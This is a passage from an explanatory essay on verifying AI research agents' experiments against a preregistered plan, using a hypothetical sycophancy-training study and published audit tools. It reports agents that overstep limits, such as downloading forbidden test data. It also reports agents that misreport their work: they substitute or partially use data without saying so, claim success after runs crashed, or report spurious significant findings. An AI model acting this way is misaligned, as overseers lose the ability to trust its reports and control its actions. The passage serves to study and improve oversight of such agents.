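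Waks and Glocker have built only a small part of this. Their software can accept or reject another attempt at a failed run in studies that opt in, and they have tested this in one integration test. In a separate audit of the accounting, the run list had four entries, and the software still counted four after recording two retries, with no run left unexplained. They have specified how to handle early stopping and results that arrive out of order, but have not implemented it. They also have not tested how often their checks would block a change that the policy allows, which matters because researchers will switch off a system that keeps stopping legitimate work.

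### When the memory runs out

Suppose five of the twelve treatment runs in the caving experiment crash because the GPU runs out of memory. File P contains a few very long dialogues, and the random order of the training examples sometimes puts two of them in the same batch. The control file has the same total length but no dialogues as long as these, so all twelve control runs finish.

The plan has one adaptation rule, which lets the agent restart a run once with the same seed after a machine fault. Restarting doesn't help here because the seed fixes the order of the examples, so the restarted run reaches the same two dialogues and crashes at the same point. If the agent does nothing else, the treatment arm has seven completed runs, fewer than the minimum of ten, and the result is inconclusive. The agent could try four other things.

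| Change | What it alters | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Split each batch into parts, and update the model once per batch | Almost nothing, if the code is right | Allow by a rule written in advance |
| Use smaller batches | How the model learns | Amendment, and restart all 24 runs |
| Cut long dialogues short | The treatment itself | New study |
| Drop the crashed seeds | The run list | Forbidden to the agent |

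*Splitting batches.* Training computes a gradient for each example, which indicates how to adjust the model's weights, and then updates the model with the average over the batch. With 32 examples, the average is

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₃₂) / 32.

The agent can process the examples eight at a time, or one at a time if necessary, then add up the gradients and divide by 32. The sum is the same, and the computer needs memory for only a few examples at once. Rounding will make the final model slightly different, but it won't favour either arm.

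The code can still go wrong. Language models usually average over words instead of examples. If one part of a batch has 1,000 words and another has 3,000, the second should count three times as much. Code that averages each part separately and then averages the results gives them equal weight. Long dialogues would then have too little influence, and only the treatment arm contains very long ones. Some networks also calculate statistics across all the examples they process together, and splitting a batch changes those statistics. The researcher could therefore write the rule like this:

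> If a run exceeds the available memory, the agent may restart it with the same seed and process each batch in parts. Before doing so, it must compare the gradients from whole and split batches on ten batches that fit in memory. If they differ by more than rounding error, it must stop and ask. When it splits a batch, it must add the gradients from the parts, weighted by number of words, before each update. Completed runs remain valid, and the report must list the runs that used this rule.

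The plan she approved on Friday has no such rule, so the agent needs an amendment this time. She can approve it with little risk because nobody has seen a caving rate yet.

*Smaller batches.* Reducing the batch from 32 to 16 examples makes the model update twice as often in each pass through the data, with each update based on half as many examples. A learning rate that worked for 32 may be too high for 16. If the agent shrank the batches only in the five crashed runs, those runs would differ from the control runs in batch size as well as in the practice dialogues, and the comparison would be flawed even if the researcher approved the change. The researcher can approve smaller batches for both arms if the agent trains all 24 models again. The record should keep the earlier runs, including those that crashed.

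An agent might shorten the training inputs by limiting every dialogue to a fixed number of words, a routine setting in most training software. In the practice dialogues, the assistant keeps to its answer after the user objects, and this important part comes at the end. Cutting the longest dialogues could remove it, leaving examples in which the user objects and the assistant never responds. The experiment would then no longer test the method in the plan. The researcher may also want to know whether shortened dialogues work, but that is a separate question that needs its own plan.

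*Dropping seeds.* The five crashed runs stay on the run list as failures. If the agent replaced them with seeds 13 to 17, it would be selecting runs after seeing which ones failed, and in one arm only, even though the order of the examples probably has little to do with caving. If the researcher approves replacements, the report must still account for the original five. She could instead accept seven runs per arm, chosen by a rule that ignores the results, such as taking the same seeds in both arms. She would also have to amend the minimum of ten, and the interval would widen from 2.5 points either side of the estimate to about 3.5. Once anyone has seen the caving rates, she should not make either change, and the verdict should remain "inconclusive".

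### The cost of stopping to ask

If the first crash happens at 11 p.m. on Friday and the researcher reads her messages at 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent waits 58 hours. Eight processors rented at $3 an hour each would cost about $1,400 in that time. The delay removes much of the reason for giving the work to an agent.

While the agent waits for her decision, it can finish the runs that the fault doesn't affect. It can also train the five models with split batches in a separate folder, but they count only if she approves the amendment before anyone tests them. If she refuses, the computing time spent on them is wasted. This puts some pressure on her, because it is harder to refuse a change once the models are trained.

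Frequent questions also lead to careless approvals. A researcher who gets forty requests in a weekend, thirty-nine of them about folder names and software versions, will probably approve the fortieth without reading it. The amendment record will then show her approval of a change she never considered. She can reduce the number of requests by writing rules for recurring faults. Willroth and Atherton recommend that laboratories register standard operating procedures for routine choices. A laboratory could do the same for memory errors, crashed machines and corrupted downloads, and refer to that document in every new plan. For the remaining requests, the agent should state which arm the change affects and whether anyone has seen results, so that she can find the dangerous ones quickly.

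In principle, the agent should ask when the expected cost of a wrong decision is greater than the cost of waiting. Suppose waiting until Monday costs $1,400 and repeating the experiment would cost $5,000. If a change has a 1% chance of altering the verdict, the expected loss is $50 and the agent shouldn't wait. If the chance is 40%, the expected loss is $2,000 and the agent should wait. But the agent has to estimate that chance itself, and its estimate may be wrong. The coding agent that replaced a tree search with a simpler method thought it had preserved the project's core idea. An agent with that belief would estimate the risk as close to zero and wouldn't ask.

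The researcher should therefore not rely on the agent to recognise an important change. A program can compare the configuration file with the approved version before each run and block the run if a protected setting differs. It has to ignore folder paths and similar details, or it will keep stopping the work unnecessarily. For the caving experiment, the protected settings would include the batch size, the maximum input length, the learning rate, the data files and the list of seeds. The program would then catch smaller batches, shortened dialogues and missing seeds even if the agent considered them routine. It would not catch an error in the code that splits the batches, so the rule for splitting includes its own test.

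## Checking finished work against the plan

On Monday morning the researcher has a folder for each training run, a table of results and a report concluding that the practice dialogues work. She can check them against her plan in five steps. It makes sense to start with the quickest, because a fault found early can make the later steps pointless. For example, if a third of the treatment runs are missing, it isn't worth spending days retraining models.

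| Check | Main cost | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Are all runs and files present? | Seconds of computing | A program |
| Do the data, seeds and settings match? | Seconds of computing | A program, where the plan gives exact values |
| Does the code do what the plan describes? | Hours of reading | A human or AI reader, helped by tests |
| Do the numbers recur on re-running? | Up to days of computing | A program, once a person has set the tolerance |
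| Does the claim stay within its scope? | An expert's attention | A person, for all but the simplest wording |

The last check needs hardly any computing, but someone who understands the subject has to do it, and that person's time is usually scarcer.

### Runs and files

A program can compare the run list with the folders on disk. It checks each of the 24 folders for the settings, the training log, the final model and the 500 answers, and reports anything missing or empty. A failed run has no final model, so the program checks for the failure log instead.

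Missing runs can change the verdict. Suppose the control arm averages 30% caving over 12 runs, and the agent's table contains only eight treatment runs, which average 22%. The apparent gain is 8 points. If the rates vary by 3 points between runs in both arms, the 95% interval goes from about 5.1 to 10.9 points. A reader who knew the 5-point rule but not the run list would call the experiment a success. If the four missing runs would have scored 38%, the treatment average is really

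(8 × 22 + 4 × 38) / 12 ≈ 27.3%.

The gain is then 2.7 points and misses the 5-point bar.

The researcher may never find out what the four missing runs would have scored, but she can calculate that the measured gain would drop below 5 points if they averaged more than 31%, which is only slightly worse than the control arm. She doesn't need to speculate, because under her plan any result with fewer than ten completed runs in an arm is inconclusive.

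### Data, seeds and settings

A program that enforces the protected settings before each run can also compare the finished runs with the approved version and check the hashes of the data files. It would detect that a run had used seed 13 or that the agent had replaced the file of ordinary dialogues.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two AI research systems an invented classification task and the data for it. Both systems sometimes generated their own data or used only part of the data provided, and didn't mention this in the papers they wrote. Checking the file's hash would reveal a substituted file. To detect partial use of the right file, the checking program also has to compare the number of training examples in the log with the number in the plan.

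A matching hash proves that the agent used the right file, but not that the data in it are sound. This matters more when the plan requires the agent to collect or build the data. One of the studies in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* used 280 small tables of scientific measurements, half of them with an inserted fault such as mixed units or duplicated rows. A program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and none of the clean ones. An AI auditor flagged 65 faulty tables and four clean ones. Together they flagged 112 of the faulty tables.

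The auditor was useful for finding faults that required reasoning about what the columns meant. In one table it pointed out that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have an average radius of 1.6 picometres, a value the study had converted to another unit. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which the values to be predicted had been shuffled, because finding those faults means comparing many rows.

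### Code and text

A program can confirm that the batch size is 32, but it can't determine from the plan's wording whether the scoring code counts refusals as caving, so someone has to read that code. The researcher can make this easier by writing ten answers by hand, including a refusal and an unreadable one, working out the caving rate herself, and checking whether the agent's code gives the same figure.

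AI models can do some of the reading. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches between research papers (mostly on AI) and their code, leaving out trivial implementation details. In one, the paper described a layer that multiplies its input by a learned factor, but the code limited that factor to between 0 and 1. The best two of the 22 models they tested found 46.7% of the mismatches.

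Later in the year, *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did considerably better on the same mismatches by searching in both directions. Some of its AI agents take statements from the paper being checked and look for the matching code, while others start from the code and look for a mention in the paper. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, this raised the share of mismatches found from 58.7% for a single agent to 75.0%. But precision (the share of reported mismatches that are genuine) fell from 91.5% to 74.2%, because the agents reported trivial details and read requirements into general statements. The complete system adds a stage in which the agents correct each other's readings of the paper, and a filter that removes details that don't matter to the paper's claims. It found 80.4% of the mismatches with a precision of 93.7%.

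The checker still missed about a fifth of the known mismatches. Misses are worse than false alarms because a person can dismiss a false alarm after looking at the code, but has no reason to look where the checker flagged nothing.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that models had most trouble with steps that appear in the code but not in the paper. These are hard to spot because the checker can't use the paper to know what to look for, and code is full of harmless details that no paper would mention. An undisclosed exclusion is one such step. If the agent had added a line that drops answers shorter than three words, the checker would have to find that line among thousands and recognise that it affects the caving rate.

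How the task is described also affects what an AI reader reports. In another study from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, an auditor read programs that each carried out one step of a larger scientific problem. When the description began with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs in at least one of eight readings, sometimes because a single step did not solve the whole problem. When a revised description gave the step as the task and put the whole problem at the end as background, the auditor flagged 36.0% of the correct programs, but the share of faulty programs it flagged also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. Some of the remaining objections were reasonable, because the benchmark's instructions contradict its tests in places. A researcher who uses an AI reader should probably ask it about one item of the plan at a time and mark the rest as background.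 She will still get false alarms, and some disagreements about whether code matches a text have no clear answer.

### Repeating the work

The researcher can repeat the caving experiment at three levels. Recomputing the table from the 12,000 saved answers takes seconds and reveals any number that the agent miscalculated or typed in without calculating it. Putting the 500 questions to the saved models again takes longer but would expose invented answers. Retraining the models takes the longest, but only retraining tests whether a saved model came from the training described in its log.

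Tracing each number in the report back to a log requires no re-running, but it can miss a wrong number that also appears in the log. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* tested this check on 74 faulty reports on small scientific calculations. A program that traced the numbers flagged all 49 cases where the report, the results file and the log disagreed somewhere, but none of the 25 where the same wrong number appeared in all three.

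An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually after working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of its 23 objections rested on wrong calculations. The auditor also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be correct, but eight of these flags identified real mistakes introduced when the reports were put together. This method works only for calculations small enough to do by hand, which excludes results such as a language model's caving rate that no reader can work out from the training code.

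Re-running also needs a tolerance, because retraining a model on graphics processors rarely gives exactly the same result. In the study of faulty reports, re-running the programs missed four faults because the correct answer was close to zero and the fault changed it by less than the software's default tolerance. The researcher could retrain one control model twice with the same seed to measure how much the caving rate varies between identical runs, and set the tolerance before she looks at the other runs.

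To save money, she might retrain six of the 24 models, chosen at random. Suppose three of the 24 runs departed from the plan. Her sample leaves out 18 runs, so the chance that it leaves out one particular departing run is 18/24. Given that, the chance that it also leaves out another is 17/23, and for the last one it is 16/22. The chance of including at least one is therefore

1 − (18 × 17 × 16) / (24 × 23 × 22) ≈ 0.60.

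She has a 40% chance of missing all three. If only one run had departed from the plan, she would have a 75% chance of missing it. To have a better than 90% chance of including at least one of the three, she would need to retrain 13 models, more than half of the experiment. Sampling is much better at finding widespread faults. If half the runs had departed from the plan, a sample of six would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

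Even if the sample includes a run that departed from the plan, repeating that run may not reveal the departure, because the caving rate may change by less than the tolerance. The researcher should also choose the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't take special care over the runs she will repeat.

### Claims and registrations

A program can check that the verdict in the report matches the decision rule's output, but someone has to check whether the wording claims more than the plan allows.

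People seldom compare a paper with its plan. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. The paper describes software, also called RegCheck, built to reduce the work of comparison. The user uploads a registration and a paper and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The software divides both documents into short passages and retrieves the most relevant ones. A language model then judges whether they show a deviation, no deviation or too little information to tell. The software's report quotes both documents so that the user can make the final judgement. Each run takes one to ten minutes and costs about 40 cents on average.

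In uniAKTUELL's interview *Bern-Based AI Tool for more reliable research*, Cummins explains that a fixed procedure selects RegCheck's quotations, so the tool can't invent any. It can still retrieve the wrong passage. Researchers who write Cochrane reviews, the summaries of medical evidence that many clinical guidelines rely on, are already supposed to look for discrepancies between a study's plan and the finished work, but rarely do. Cummins and his colleagues plan to build RegCheck into INSPECT-SR, a tool for assessing the studies in these reviews.

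Cummins and colleagues believe RegCheck is accurate based on informal use, but as of January 2026 they had not published a formal test. Researchers disagree about what counts as a deviation, so there is no agreed set of right answers to test the tool against. The team therefore plans to test whether RegCheck agrees with human raters as often as the raters agree with one another, and to try it on artificial documents with known inconsistencies.

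Better figures exist for the narrower task of comparing the outcomes researchers register before a clinical trial with those in the results they later post to the same registry. Ying, Vorland and colleagues tested software for this in *Using GPT to Identify Changes in Clinical Trial Outcomes Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Three OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025 each answered a series of small questions, and the software used the majority answer. On 150 trials, the models matched registered outcomes to posted ones with 99.8% accuracy. They were 87% to 95% accurate at detecting changes in details such as the measurement method or time point. The posted results left out 199 of the planned outcomes and added 428 new ones.

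These figures are preliminary. Accuracy can also overstate how well a checker performs when changes are rare, because a program that always answered "no change" would be right most of the time. If mistakes on the five details were independent, the models would get all five right for only about 60% of outcomes. The models took about two minutes per trial, but people then needed 27 minutes to evaluate the answers.

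Both tools compare one text with another. If a plan specifies 24 models and an agent runs 20 but reports 24, RegCheck would find no deviation.

A filed plan may also fail to cover the main claim. In *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported that new psychology findings replicated at a high rate, and argued that this justified confidence in methods for making research more rigorous. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in 2024, after a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer led to an investigation of more than seven months (Jessica Hullman, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, 2024). According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title had not been preregistered, although the article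 stated that they had been. The notice also mentions "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

Readers of the article alone had little reason to doubt those statements. To test them, a checker has to list the measures and analyses behind the headline claim and look for each one in the dated plan. When an agent writes "preregistered" in its abstract, a checker has to do the same.

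### What a reviewer cannot see without the plan

A table with 12 control runs and eight treatment runs could follow the plan exactly, if the researcher planned fewer treatment runs because the treatment was expensive. It could also come from a study that planned 12 of each but is missing four treatment runs. If the missing runs left no trace, the agent hands over the same package in both cases.

Waks and Glocker use an example of this kind, with a file that one study contract requires and another makes optional. A reviewer with fixed rules must give both packages the same verdict and so gets one of them wrong. Guessing doesn't help. A reviewer who objects with probability *p* will catch the incomplete study with probability *p* and wrongly accuse the complete one with the same probability. If the two kinds of study are equally common, the share of correct verdicts is

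½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

whatever the value of *p*. A more capable model would do no better, because the information isn't in the package. The reviewer's best option is to say so and ask for the plan.

Waks and Glocker also ran a small test with eight pairs of study packages, each pair consisting of a clean version and a copy with one fault. Eighteen AI judges, all models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, read the 16 packages one at a time. They were not given the plan or told which packages belonged together. For each package, they could report a defect, call the package clean or abstain, and the instructions told them to abstain if they had too little information.

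The altered packages produced 18 × 8 = 144 cases. The judges flagged 104 of these, abstained in 32 and returned no usable answer in eight. They never called an altered package clean. They flagged only one of the 144 clean cases, but abstained in 63. Their success depended heavily on the type of fault:

| Fault | Judges who flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Approved and executed versions have different hashes | 18 |
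| Arms received different seeds, training budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| Claim about outside settings rests only on internal evidence | 17 |
| List of files for reconstructing the study is incomplete | 17 |
| Executed job differs from the approved one | 16 |
| File doesn't match its recorded hash | 16 |
| No statement of how the data were split and grouped | 2 |
| Required results file is missing | 1 |

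A careful reader can find the first six faults because they leave a contradiction inside the package. The last two are omissions, so to spot them a reader needs to know what the package should have contained. Some packages still included parts of the approval record, such as the hashes, which is how judges without the plan could notice a difference from the approved version.

A rule-based program caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms on the clean packages. But it had the approved plan, and for each pair Waks and Glocker gave it the rule for the fault they had inserted. The comparison therefore can't show that programs are better checkers than language models. Waks and Glocker have proposed but not yet run a test in which programs and models get the same information. The judges' instructions listed both kinds of omission among the defects to look for, but also stated that absence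 of evidence is not evidence of a defect, which may have lowered the judges' score on omissions. Waks and Glocker also wrote all eight pairs themselves, and the 144 cases are repeated readings of those pairs.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych came closer to isolating the effect of information by giving the same models the same task with and without the paper that the code was supposed to implement. Without the paper, the leading models found about half as many of the real mismatches. They still found some, partly because many code repositories include a summary of the paper and the models may have remembered some papers from training.

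### ABE-Ralph

When an agent's job is to reproduce a published study, the original paper can serve as the plan. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) describes ABE-Ralph, a system that turns a paper into a structured contract, has an agent reproduce the experiments, and checks the outcome. The contract has three kinds of constraint. Structural constraints name the components the code must contain, such as a particular type of network layer. Procedural constraints set requirements for the data and training, such as a minimum number of training examples. Evaluative constraints specify the metrics, the comparisons and the claims under test.

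Yu and colleagues describe three levels of verification, all of which a reproduction must pass:

1. *Numbers.* The method must compare with the baseline in the same direction as in the original paper, and its score *m* must be close to the published score *m\**, so that |*m* − *m\**| / |*m\**| is no greater than a set tolerance.
2. *Logic.* A language model judges whether the experiment supports the paper's claims.
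3. *Structure.* A program analyses the code to see whether the required components are there and fit together as in the original method.

They tried the system on 30 well-known machine learning methods. The code ran successfully in 93% of cases, but only 13 of the 30 reproductions were free of the faults they were looking for. The other 17 had one or more of five types:

| Type of failure | Runs | Example |
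|---|---|---|
| Core method or comparison missing | 5 | The agent tested a language model on tasks of its own choice instead of the paper's |
| Silent change to the procedure | 6 | The agent trained a summarisation model from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained version |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | With little data and no pretraining, an older type of image model beat the new one |
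| Right numbers under unexpected names | 2 | The agent saved the results in a file with a non-standard name |
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | All nine runs on simulated robots crashed, but the report claimed success on the basis of a simpler task |

The counts are uncertain because the published procedures are weaker than the three levels suggest. The first-level procedure checks that the results file has entries for the right datasets and methods, but doesn't compare the scores with the published ones. At the second level, the language model reads the paper's claims and the agent's own report, so it is in much the same position as Waks and Glocker's judges. The third-level procedure searches the main program for the names of required components, but an agent could include a component without using it properly.

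The overall verdict comes from the language model's reading. A missing component can turn it into a failure, and a missing results file can lower it, but the first level otherwise has no effect on it. The system then assigns failure types partly by searching for phrases such as "upper bound" or "from scratch". It could therefore miss a shortcut that an agent described in other words, or wrongly label an agent that honestly mentioned training from scratch.

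Yu and colleagues' research questions don't cover how often the checks are right. To measure that, people would have to label a set of runs independently and compare their labels with the system's. The paper's accounts of individual runs also differ in places. In one part, an agent replaced a text generator with a lookup of exact matches and reached the expected scores. In another, the same experiment scored 1.8% when retrieval failed, and the fault was that the model had answered from memory. A language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the paper's example contract, so an error in its reading of the paper would carry over into every later check.

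### Giving the checker the full record

A checker that has the plan also needs a record of what the agent did. Luo and colleagues asked an AI auditor to detect faults in AI-generated research, such as choosing which experiments to report based on their test scores. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the final paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

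The research system in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record organised for checking. It saves every question it investigates, along with the answer, the code and the data at that point. Separate audit agents can search these records, repeat an analysis or trace a claim to its source. To test the auditors, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a finished project on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol reached an F1 score of 0.965 with access to the records and 0.268 with the report alone. A score of 1 means that the auditor found every altered claim and raised no false alarms.

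The auditor did less well on the records of two other research systems, even though those records usually contained the evidence. In one altered report, the figure for data coverage had been changed from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits detected the change, because the summary referred to another file for the true value. Logging everything is not enough if the checker can't find the relevant entry. The plan for the caving experiment could therefore require a table that links each number in the report to its source file.

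Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors inserted into an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the full record and an audit agent. The first group reported 21 problems, of which one matched an inserted error, and the second reported 33, of which 14 matched. With four people in each group, this is only a rough indication of the benefit, and it doesn't separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the extra records. The inserted errors also misrepresented what was in the code or logs, so a search of the records should find them. Comparing the paper with the records wouldn't reveal an error in the original design, because the two would agree.

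The audit agents also found a real breach in a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations. The research agent had downloaded the test data despite instructions not to, and later used predictions derived from them. An audit agent traced the predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. Queen and colleagues restored the project to the end of the fifth round, blocked the relevant web addresses and continued from there. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

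## What a match with the plan proves and what it leaves open

If every run is present, the code passes its tests and the report contains only claims the plan allows, the researcher can be fairly sure that the agent carried out her experiment. She still doesn't know whether the experiment was a good test of her idea or whether its conclusion is true. Waks and Glocker don't claim that their own software can settle either question.

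The caving plan has a weakness that comparing it with the finished work would not reveal. In all 500 test questions the user believes something false, so a model that contradicted every user would never cave. The practice dialogues might teach a model to do that, because the assistant in them keeps disagreeing with the user. The agent could train all 24 models exactly as planned, find a 20-point drop in the caving rate and report it correctly. The researcher would then mistake a model that disagrees more often for a more truthful one.

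She could have guarded against this with a second set of questions in which the user is right. These would serve as a negative control, a case in which the method should change nothing. She could also add a positive control, a case in which the test should show a difference, by running the test on a model she already knows gives in to the user less often. If the test showed no difference there, a null result for her own method would mean little. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, advise authors to put such checks in the plan so that reviewers can tell whether the study was able to test its hypothesis, whatever the main result.

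Even a good test can give a wrong answer by chance. Imagine that a laboratory tries 100 training methods, of which 10 work. Each study follows a sound plan that passes a working method 80% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time. The laboratory can expect 8 true successes and 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false ones, so

4.5 / (8 + 4.5) = 36%

of its successes are false. If the agents chose their analyses after seeing the data, the false successes could be far more numerous. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant finding on 54% of datasets that contained no effect. If half of the 90 useless methods passed, there would be 45 false successes and at most 10 true ones, so more than 80% would be false. A followed plan therefore makes a success much more believable, but the laboratory would still need to repeat the experiments to find out which successes are real.

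### What fixed plans have achieved in human research

If plans prevent researchers from selecting favourable results, studies with plans should report fewer successes. The largest difference appears in registered reports, which reviewers accept before the results exist. In *An excess of positive results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

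Scheel and colleagues did not match their registered reports and ordinary articles by journal or topic. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, paired each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, as similar as possible in topic and design. She also counted every hypothesis instead of only the first. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in registered reports and 78% in ordinary articles. This gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, but still large.

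The plan may not be responsible for all of it. Chambers and Tzavella note that researchers who are sure of publication may test riskier ideas, and that the format may attract people who were already careful about reporting. About half of the hypotheses in registered reports come from replications, which researchers may undertake because they doubt the original finding. Guaranteed publication also adds null results that would otherwise have gone unpublished, which makes the literature as a whole more accurate without making any single study more likely to be right.

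A hypothesis can also fail because the experiment was poor, so the share of failures is weak evidence of the quality of the tests. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes more direct evidence from an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They gave the registered reports much higher marks for the rigour of their methods and analysis, and similar marks for novelty and creativity. Reviewers of a registered report can ask for a missing control while there is still time to add it, which might explain part of the difference in rigour.

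Ordinary preregistration, without review or a promise of publication, has a weaker record. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues examined 300 pairs of preregistrations and published studies, and matched 193 of them with similar studies that had no preregistration. They found no sign that preregistration reduced p-hacking. About 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others, and the difference in effect sizes was too small to distinguish from chance. However, the preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging about 960 compared with 537.

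This null result is uncertain. If the true share of positive results is 68% in the other studies, the 99% interval that van den Akker and colleagues report would allow a share from about 55% to 79% in the preregistered ones. They also had to count results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, they looked up the result of each planned hypothesis. The other studies had no list of planned hypotheses, so they counted nearly every test in the results section, probably including some whose outcome didn't matter to the researchers. This would lower the share of positive results in the comparison group and could hide a real benefit of preregistration. The preregistered studies had all earned a badge or a prize, so their authors may have differed from other psychologists. Many of the preregistered studies departed from their plans, so the comparison measures the effect of having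 a plan more than the effect of following one.

Economists can register a trial without saying how they will analyse it, so the effect of registration can be studied separately from the effect of an analysis plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Of these articles, 83 reported preregistered trials, and 44 of the 83 had a full analysis plan. They looked for a surplus of results just above the threshold for significance at the 5% level, which is a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.96. If nobody selects results, about as many should fall just above 1.96 as just below it. A surplus just above suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance, or that journals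 rejected results that fell just short.

Registration alone made no visible difference to the bunching. There was less of it around the 5% threshold in trials with a full analysis plan and in registered trials with a discussion of sample size or statistical power. Here too, the groups differed in other ways. For instance, articles in the five most prestigious journals were 25 percentage points more likely to be preregistered, and Brodeur and colleagues could adjust only for characteristics they had recorded. They call their study exploratory because they can't prove that they posted their plan before analysing any data.

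Most scientists think there are no psychic effects to find. If they are right, about 5% of parapsychology tests should be significant by chance. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found significant results in 16% of the studies on one parapsychology register and in 46.6% of unregistered studies published over the same period. The rate for registered studies was much lower, but still higher than chance alone would produce. The unregistered studies had all been published in journals, so some of the difference between the two rates may come from journals' preference for positive results.

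These studies suggest that a plan helps more when it fixes more of the experiment and when someone else examines it more closely. The same pattern could arise if more careful researchers choose the more demanding formats. Assigning the formats at random could separate the two explanations. This would be fairly easy with AI agents, since a laboratory could give copies of the same agent the same question, some with a plan and some without.

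Evidence from AI research is scarce. The computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen checked the twenty highest-ranked AI journals and found that none accepted registered reports. The field publishes mainly at annual conferences, whose single round of review leaves no time to assess a plan before the experiment. The studies of psychologists and economists may understate what a plan could do for an AI agent, because those researchers were free to ignore their plans. A laboratory can block an agent's run if its settings differ from the approved ones.

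### Whether matching code to a plan takes judgement

Bowkis and colleagues class writing experiment code as a crisp task, which would make the agent's part of the work the easiest to check. But they grant that tasks which appear crisp contain many judgement calls about details. For example, an agent that searches for ways to make a model misbehave has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to interpret what the model did.

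Deciding whether code matches a written plan may itself be a fuzzy task, meaning one without a clear-cut check. In programming competitions, each problem comes with a program that checks the answers. An experiment has no such checker, because only the researcher knows what she meant by her plan. Tests written by the agent will confirm that the code does what the agent intended, and the agent's documentation will describe the same intention. On this view, people have to understand the code before they rely on its results.

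The caving plan defines the caving rate as the percentage of questions on which the model chooses the user's wrong option, but it doesn't specify how a program should recognise a choice. This omission can serve as a test case for both positions. Suppose the correct answer is B, the user believes C, and the model replies, "It's B, though I can see why many people say C." A program that takes the first option mentioned will record B, while one that takes the last will record C and count the reply as caving.

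The practice dialogues teach politeness, so replies like this would be more common in the treatment arm. Suppose the control models cave on 30% of questions, while the treatment models cave on 20% and give the polite reply on another 10%. Under the first option, the treatment arm scores 20% and the method succeeds with a gain of 10 points. The interval runs from about 7.5 to 12.5 if the rates vary by 3 points between runs. Under the last option, the treatment arm scores 30%, the same as the control arm, so the method fails. The agent could write either program without departing from the plan.

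Once someone has chosen the rule, writing the program is as crisp a task as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, and any programmer can confirm that the code takes the last option mentioned. But the plan doesn't specify that rule, so neither a person nor an AI tool that compares code with a text could confirm from the plan that it is the right one. The critics of the classification are therefore right about this detail, and a plan will usually contain others like it.

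Their conclusion that people must understand the code is too broad for this case, though. The researcher could find the problem without reading any code, by comparing a sample of the models' answers with the scores the program gave them. A scoring fault has to affect at least 5% of the answers in an arm to shift its caving rate by 5 points. If she reads 60 answers chosen at random from that arm, the chance of missing every affected one is at most

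0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

She would also have to recognise the fault, which is easy when a polite reply has been marked as caving. She can then prevent this fault in future studies by asking models to end with a line that contains only a letter.

Faults in the training code are harder to find this way because they don't leave a list of wrong answers to read. If the program cut off the end of every long dialogue, the models would just come out a little different. To find the fault, someone has to inspect the training data or understand the code that prepared it. Waiting for suspicious results isn't enough, because a fault that raised the control arm's caving rate would make the method look good and might go unnoticed.

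A person can reasonably focus on understanding the code that prepares the data, assigns the arms and scores the answers. The rest of the program matters less, provided it can't change the data, assignments or scores. Mathematicians can rely on a checker much more, because they can state a theorem in a formal language such as Lean and have a program verify every step of the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

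### How sound studies can add up to a wrong verdict

Bowkis and colleagues raise a larger objection, which would hold even if agents wrote perfect code. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable AI system is aligned, because that would mean putting it in a position to cause serious harm and seeing what it did. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, or the behaviour of weaker models trained to misbehave, and then judge what the results imply about the system they care about. The caving rate on multiple-choice questions is also a stand-in, and a model that rarely caves on them might still flatter a user who asks for advice about a failing business.

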